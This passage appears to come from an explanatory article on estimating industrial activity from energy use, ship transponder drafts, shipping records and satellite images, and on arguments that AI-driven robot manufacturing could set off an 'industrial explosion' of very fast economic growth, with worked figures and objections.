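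Measures of freight, energy and materials hold up better because they depend on the product. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 MWh of electricity whether people or robots tend the smelter, so a smelter that averages 500 MW for a year makes about 310,000 tons:

500 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 14 MWh per ton ≈ 310,000 tons

Better technology changes the ratio slowly, by a few percent over many years. Piles of ore and coal stand outdoors, and an analyst can estimate their volume from their width and the length of their shadows. These methods suit heavy industry best. Tons and megawatt-hours are a poor guide to the value of phones, software or medicines, and a truckload of phones or medicines can be worth tens of millions of dollars.

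### Following the ships

A ship's transponder broadcasts more than the ship's identity, position and course. Every few minutes it also sends the destination and the draft, the depth of the hull below the waterline. A loaded ship sits deeper, so the change in draft at a port gives a rough weight for the cargo. For a bulk carrier 225 meters long and 32 meters wide, with a hull that fills about 90% of that rectangle at the waterline, each extra meter of draft means about 6,600 tons:

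225 × 32 × 0.9 × 1.025 tons per cubic meter ≈ 6,600 tons

The crew types in the draft by hand and may forget to update it. An error of half a meter would shift the estimate by 3,300 tons.

The signal identifies the ship but not the owner of the cargo. If a steel company charters a whole ship and unloads it at a private dock, an outsider can follow the company's ore from the mine to the furnace. The tenant problem arises at sea when a firm orders only ten containers of shelving from overseas. The largest container ships carry more than 20,000 standard containers, so the firm's order would be about 0.05% of the load, and the ship would sail with or without it.

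Shipping documents can supply some of the information that remote sensors miss. A bill of lading, the receipt a carrier issues for cargo, normally names the sender and the recipient. The United States makes much of this information public for goods arriving by sea, and data companies sell searchable versions. But an importer can ask the government to keep its name confidential, and the named recipient may be only the freight company that handled the delivery. An AI-run shop that bought its stock from a local wholesaler would not appear in these records.

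Trucks have no equivalent public signal. Fleet owners usually track their vehicles by satellite navigation, and toll systems record some trips, but outsiders need permission or a court order to see those records.

### The case for an industrial explosion

The view from above would change very little if robots like those in the Mercedes-Benz trial only replaced workers in existing factories. It would change much more if robots built more robots and the factories to make them. Researchers call the resulting runaway growth an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* both discuss three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots and automated factories reproduce themselves without human labor. In the third, machines build products atom by atom, using technology that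 does not yet exist. Davidson and MacAskill consider an argument that output could eventually double every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that humanity's economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Three eras are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that growth has sped up enormously before.

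The most detailed calculation, in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), covers the second phase. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and argues that it could then operate robots as well. He starts from 2017 US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it has. He then adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

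A simplified version shows why the answer is so short. Suppose that an automated economy needs $1.20 of machines and buildings to produce $1 of output a year, after paying for materials and repairs. The time it takes to double is then:

0.69 × 1.2 ÷ share of output reinvested

It doubles in 0.83 years (10 months) if it reinvests everything, and in 20 months if it reinvests half. The $1.20 was chosen to match Binder's figure of 20 months for half. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use now because nobody would be available to staff them.

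Robot labor would also be cheap, by Binder's estimate. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks:

$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 hours) ≈ 42 days

That leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing that controls the robot. But even if the robot worked at half the speed for half the day, it would take only about 24 weeks.

### Objections

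The premise is the most doubtful part of the argument. Binder acknowledges that current AI is not close to doing everything people can do, and robots that can't load a washing machine won't be able to build a power plant soon. Past forecasts about robots have been wrong in both directions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall that South Korea's information minister predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020, while the robotics expert in the Scientific American interview underestimated what simple machines could learn. The argument is about how fast growth could be once robots are good enough, and is almost no help in predicting when that will happen.

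Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But freed workers would help much more slowly if the remaining tasks required rare skills, such as those needed to commission a chip factory.

Raw materials look like a weaker obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out. An economy that used no fossil fuels would depend on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and would take closer to two years than one to double.

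Getting started would take longer than the yearly doubling suggests, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Governments could also restrict the robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, although many robot bodies come from China. Binder thinks one country's limits would mostly shift production elsewhere, since any country that allowed the robots would grow much richer. That is plausible for a ban by one US state, but less convincing for an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips, because every robot workforce would need those chips.

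### From fuller parking lots to fields of solar panels

| Phase | Assumed pace | What observers would see from above |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Several years for total output to double | Fuller parking lots, more trucks, busy factories that used to stand idle |
| Robots build robots and factories | One to two years per doubling | New factories, mines and power plants, with few cars |
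| Atom-by-atom manufacturing | Perhaps a week per doubling | Sites that grow visibly between two satellite passes |

Binder expects that people might crowd into factories during the initial boom, because physical goods would suddenly be worth more and robots would still be scarce. Car counts would then rise before they fell, and an analyst waiting for empty parking lots would miss the start of the boom.

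The second phase would be very hard to hide because an economy growing this way mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, which leave the largest footprints. The United States uses about 4,500 TWh of electricity a year. If a large solar farm produces about 0.1 TWh per square kilometer a year, doubling the supply with solar power would take about 45,000 square kilometers of panels, slightly more than the area of Switzerland. Analysts could map nearly all of it from free satellite images. If AI-run organizations moved into heavy industry on this scale, the visible share of their activity would grow, even if their managers needed very little computing.

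The third phase is too speculative for reliable predictions, but weekly doubling could not go on for long. If one square kilometer of factories doubled in area every week, it would cover all the land on Earth in just over 27 weeks. The factories would have to produce far more in the same space, or growth would slow well before then.

Fast growth would also make measurements outdated quickly. If industrial capacity doubled every year, a six-month-old estimate would be about 30% too low. If it doubled every week, a five-day-old image would show only about 60% of current capacity.
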